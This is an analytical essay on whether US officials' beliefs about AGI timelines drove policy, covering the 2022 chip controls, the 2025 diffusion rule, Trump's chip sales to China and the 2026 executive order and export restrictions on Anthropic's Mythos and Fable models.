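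The timing had more to do with chips than with AGI. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August, China responded with missiles and warships. A former official told The Wire China that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for steps already under way.

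The officials involved don't quite agree on how much AGI mattered. Chhabra recalled that the future of language models had been a big focus in 2022, while Buchanan said the controls made sense without any assumption about AGI. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the controls were originally meant to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could use against the United States, both for weapons systems and for "super powerful AI" with more general military and intelligence uses. He added that large language models had changed officials' thinking about which technologies needed protection.

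On The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan gave a reason for the controls that sounds more connected to AGI. He said they could slow China down and give America a lead, which he wanted America to use for safety and coordination, possibly including with China. Few people would plan to use up a lead this way unless they expected the technology to become dangerous. But he said this in 2025, and he presented it as his own view of how to use the lead.

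Critics have argued that such beliefs drove the controls while officials talked about China's military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware it needs. According to the essay, people worried about AI safety developed the idea to prevent misuse in general, and in 2021 and 2022 it turned into a plan to stop China from reaching AGI first. Officials, however, justified the controls by citing weapons modelling and Chinese companies' ties to the army. Dean Ball told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves."

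The critics disagree, however, about the real reason for the controls. The Cairo Review blames the race to AGI. Ball thinks the controls are about economic competition in ordinary consumer and business uses of AI. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, thinks "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. That quotation appears in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

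Miller's version fits the officials' testimony best. The Cairo Review shows fairly convincingly where their ideas about chips came from, but it doesn't quote anyone who worked on the controls giving an AGI date as a reason for them. Ball joined the government two and a half years after the controls were introduced.

But believing that more computing power makes AI better doesn't imply a timeline, since someone could believe it and expect AGI in 2027 or in 2060. The belief does explain why the US cut China off from AI chips better than older motives do. Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and to China's leading chipmaker, and had pressed the Netherlands to hold back its best chipmaking machines. A president with no interest in AGI might have continued with such measures. Cutting off AI chips as well makes much more sense if AI is going to be extremely important,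 whenever that happens.

The controls were also narrower than one would expect in a desperate race. Former officials recall that Biden told staff to "use a scalpel". In *Jake Sullivan*, a ChinaTalk interview, Schneider asked what would have happened if China had retaliated by cutting off rare earths. Sullivan said officials had considered retaliation beforehand and kept the controls limited to avoid it. Officials convinced that AGI was three years away might have accepted a greater risk of retaliation.

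Biden's officials didn't all agree with the policy they were carrying out, either. When they tightened the controls in 2023, Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip "basically equivalent" to one the new rules would ban, according to one of The Wire China's sources. The other three agencies involved and the White House refused. In December 2024 Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

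### The worldwide chip rule

The diffusion rule, the Biden administration's last big decision on chips, is better evidence that belief in short timelines affected policy. The administration published it in January 2025, with about a week left in office, and it covered chip exports to the entire world. Close allies could buy freely, and China remained cut off. About 150 countries in between faced limits, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). American companies that wanted blanket permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

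The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The requirement started at 10²⁶ training operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* put the cost of that much computing at about $70 million and said that no system had yet reached the threshold. The officials who wrote the rule were thus preparing for models that didn't exist yet, though the requirement would have no effect until somebody built one.

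A blog post from the same month, Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*, argued that the rule would work only if five bets succeeded, one of which was "the bet on AGI". A short American lead could become a lasting one if AGI was a couple of years away and would then help to build still better AI, but otherwise the lead would be worth much less. The post quoted an unnamed official who had told the *Financial Times* that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's and that "every minute counts".

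That sounds like someone who expected AGI soon. The rule's drawbacks also suggest a short timeline. Brookings warned that the rule would lower demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build computing industries without them. Such industries take years to build, so ignoring the warning made sense only for an official who expected AGI soon, for example by 2027.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the rule is concern about smuggling. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that by the end of 2024 both parties considered the diversion of technology to China the biggest risk. If Chinese companies could get banned chips through the Gulf, the 2022 controls would fail, so anyone who supported those controls would want to close that gap. This concern explains much of the rule, including the security conditions for foreign buyers,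 but it explains less well why the rule required American companies to keep half of their computing power in the United States.

Here too, the officials may have acted on a belief about scale rather than about when AGI would arrive. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control against exports, on the premise that scale in computing power matters. The administration also had only a week left in office, which was a reason to hurry regardless of AGI. Still, of all Biden's decisions, this is the one that someone who expected AGI soon would have been most likely to make, and someone who doubted it least likely.

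### The Safety Institute, electricity and jobs

The AI Safety Institute provides almost no evidence of whether beliefs about timelines changed policy. Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that its work on cyber, biological and accident risks was purely voluntary, and that it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The administration required developers only to share their safety test results, which some chief executives estimated had taken one employee a day. Buchanan, the boldest forecaster among Biden's senior advisers, defended the voluntary approach as a way to bring expertise into government and let later administrations decide how to use it. Someone who feared AGI within three years might instead have wanted the power to stop a release. Trump's officials, who had dismissed the idea that AGI would come soon, kept the institute under a new name.

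The order on AI infrastructure doesn't separate the groups much better. Biden signed it on 14 January 2025 to get data centres and their power supply built faster. Buchanan gave both national security and climate reasons for it. He agreed with Klein that it would be a problem if many of the data centres ended up in Middle Eastern petrostates. He also hoped that AI companies would pay extra for clean sources such as geothermal power, which would make them cheaper for everyone.

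Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 but replaced it the same day with another order to build data centres faster, so the revocation doesn't show that he rejected Biden's expectations for AI. Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025) lists the new order's main provisions, including priority for federal land, lighter environmental review and financial support for large projects. The two presidents disagreed about environmental rules but agreed that America needed the data centres. People who expected AGI soon and people who doubted it could both support building them as long as demand for AI kept growing.

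The administration's lack of a plan for workers is more revealing. Buchanan called its thinking about job losses "an intellectual exercise" because a serious response needed Congress and the problem would arrive after the president's term. Klein suggested that a new firm might have one person overseeing seven AI systems, and that unemployment among marketing graduates might triple while most other people noticed nothing. Buchanan also expected a large effect. Besides retraining, he mentioned a universal basic income, but he thought people need the dignity of work.

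The president's term is a poor excuse for having no plan, because the administration did many things whose benefits would come later. Biden's order supported power stations that would open under another president, and the chip controls were meant to matter for years. Biden was also running for a second term until July 2024, so for most of the period his advisers had to plan for four more years.

Whether a policy needed Congress is a better explanation, and it also fits the other decisions. Biden could restrict chip exports under existing law. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra and his colleagues "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". The Safety Institute was voluntary, and the infrastructure policy was an executive order. None of these needed a new statute, but a programme for displaced workers did. Someone who knew only the White House's powers, and not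 its advisers' timelines, could have made a good guess at this list.

Expertise may also have played a part. Several of the people with strong views on AI worked on national security and had spent years studying chips. Labour economists held no comparable position in AI policy. Klein asked whether anyone had at least used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a brief of options. Buchanan said they hadn't, because they were still trying to get the government to use AI at all.

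### Trump's race for market share

If beliefs about timelines drive policy, replacing believers with doubters should change it. Some of Biden's policies survived the change of administration. In March 2025 Buchanan pointed out that Trump had not repealed the National Security Memorandum, and Sullivan said the same that summer. Its survival isn't surprising, because someone who thought AGI was decades away could agree with its message, which Sullivan summarized as saying that America led at the frontier but was too slow to use AI for national security.

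American policy on chip exports changed much more. Within about six months, it went from rationing computing power abroad to subsidising its sale. In May 2025 David Sacks wrote on X that Biden's worldwide rule "MUST GO", and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. That July, Trump signed an order giving the department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. The government would support the best proposals with loans, guarantees and other finance.

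Sriram Krishnan said at an event that the AI race with China was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. Market share might be measured by counting the tokens, or small pieces of text, that each country's systems process, though Axios noted that this would be very hard to do for Chinese systems.

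This race, like the one in the Action Plan, has no finish line, because a country can lose market share one year and win it back the next. Someone who sees the race this way wants to sell Saudi Arabia as many chips as possible before Huawei does, while someone who expects AGI in two years has more reason to limit such sales.

The same difference affects chip sales to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the Axios event that even older American chips would help Chinese companies improve their models and so take market share from American companies. Krishnan replied that the sales took revenue from Huawei and slowed its technical progress. Both could be right, because a Chinese AI company can put new chips to work within months, while lost revenue would weaken Huawei over several years. The sales are therefore a bad idea if the next two years will decide the competition,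 but may be a good one if it lasts for twenty.

Trump's decisions on the H20 only partly follow Krishnan's logic. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within Biden's limits, and Biden left office without restricting it. Trump's administration banned its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban that summer in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. So the doubters were the first to ban the chip, although Biden's officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have done so. An unnamed Trump official defended the reversal by pointing out that the chip now required a licence, which it had not under Biden. Taking 15 percent also fits poorly with a policy of maximising market share, since it leaves Nvidia less money to grow.

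Sullivan saw a "dissonance" between the sales and the Action Plan, which says America should deny China advanced computing power. He later told The Wire China (*Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, 2026) that Trump's reversal had surprised him, because Trump's first administration had started the technology restrictions. In his view, Trump likes to escalate and then make concessions, and wanted to calm things down quickly once China pushed back hard.

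That explanation doesn't depend on any view about AGI, and a good deal of evidence supports it. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American industry badly needed. In May the United States retaliated with controls on chip-design software, which it lifted in July after China agreed to resume some rare earth sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also making his case directly to Trump, who called the H20 "obsolete". The National Security Council had closed the technology directorate that helped design the original controls. Trump could have approved the H20 sales for any of these reasons, but they would have appealed to him less if his advisers had told him that AGI was two years away.

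In December 2025 Trump went further and announced licences for Nvidia's more powerful H200. Sullivan told *The New York Times* that the decision was "nuts". Brookings defended it in February 2026, arguing that the strictest controls make sense only if superintelligence is imminent, and that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". The second claim was out of date within two months, but the first still holds, so a reader who accepts it now has a reason to want tighter controls. But Brookings made this argument after the decision, so it doesn't show how the White House reached it.

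### The two orders and the letter of 2026

By the spring of 2026, Trump's officials were worried about AI models themselves as well as who bought the chips. In April Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI soon had a model with similar capabilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines.

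The White House had planned for Trump to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives present, but pulled it at the last minute. Trump said it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development, according to the Hoover Institution. He signed a revised version on 2 June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* found that the main change from a leaked draft was a cut from 90 days to 30 in the time the government would have with a model before other trusted partners received it. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the order nearly identical to the leaked draft. The two descriptions are compatible, because the revision could have shortened that period and changed little else.

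Even the longer period would have been voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that nothing in the signed order authorises compulsory licensing. Most big developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so CSIS doubted that the order would change what they did.

The order suggests that the White House was alarmed mainly by models' hacking abilities. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that was excellent at designing AI systems but poor at hacking would presumably not qualify. An official who expected AGI soon would probably have included other dangers too. Someone who doubted that AGI was near, but had just seen what Mythos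 could do, might have written almost the same order.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much more drastic step when Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person, including its foreign employees, access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public that week. KIRO 7 reported that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone and said it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter.

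Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the crackdown an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had scrapped Biden's licence requirement for exporting model weights. Officials there had considered Biden's rules excessive, but were now restricting AI models more severely than he had.

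Lutnick's stated reason for the controls was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This concern was about misuse of two existing products. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. If officials had acted because they thought AGI was close, better safeguards on two models would probably not have persuaded them to lift the controls within 18 days.

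The government's dispute with Anthropic is a plausible alternative motive. It was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and the letter did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. However, CSIS had compared OpenAI's model with the April version of Mythos, not the newer Mythos 5. The decision was also unusually quick and involved few people, so one official's alarm or irritation could have influenced it heavily. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

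### Forecasts and demonstrated capabilities

The danger that frightened the White House in 2026 had been publicly forecast the year before, including by the government itself. In March 2025 Buchanan told Klein that more powerful AI would make it easier to find and exploit software flaws, and that older systems, such as those that run power grids, would be especially exposed during a transition period. That July, the Action Plan recommended testing models for cyber risks. But the urgent meeting, the order and the letter all came within about ten weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

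A vivid forecast of AGI had no comparable effect. JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and that same month the administration rescinded the worldwide chip rule, the Biden policy that made the most sense if the scenario was right. Vance may not have had much say over chips, but the contrast with the following spring suggests that these officials responded much more to what a model could already do than to predictions about later models.

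Sullivan made a similar claim about Congress, telling The Cognitive Revolution that on complicated subjects it "only tends to react when there are real world impacts". The Patriot Act, for example, followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. For AI, he thought the trigger might be a catastrophe or a series of smaller shocks, such as job losses in important industries or a rival's announcement of new weapons. Demonstrations of AI had made an impression on him early in his time as national security adviser, but he didn't expect them to be enough to make Congress act.

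The events of 2026 suggest that the executive branch needs less of a shock than that. When officials began drafting their order, Mythos had not caused a disaster, but it had proved able to find real flaws in software that banks and governments use every day. That was more than a staged demonstration but much less than an attack. Congress has occasionally acted on less, as when it ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. But a committee and a report are small steps, so this is only a minor exception to Sullivan's rule.

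The 2022 chip controls are a bigger exception to the idea that governments wait for a demonstration. Language models had already impressed specialists by then, but the public had not yet seen ChatGPT, and no model could do anything like what Mythos did. Biden's officials restricted one of America's most valuable industries largely because of what they expected AI to become. They could do so because the people who held that expectation were designing the policy, and existing law let them carry it out. In 2026 the officials in charge had mostly rejected such expectations, and they acted only after seeing what a working model could do.

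A demonstration can also make a forecast more believable. Someone who sees a model break into a browser will more easily believe that next year's model will do more harm. Part of the alarm over Mythos may therefore have been about its successors, although the order and Lutnick's letter concerned dangers that people could already see.

Job losses from AI are much harder to demonstrate than AI hacking. A model can find a security flaw in an afternoon, and engineers can check that the flaw is real. If unemployment among marketing graduates rises, the increase will take years to show up clearly in the statistics, and economists will argue about whether AI, interest rates or something else caused it. A government that waits for proof will probably act late on jobs, even if many of its officials expect AGI soon.
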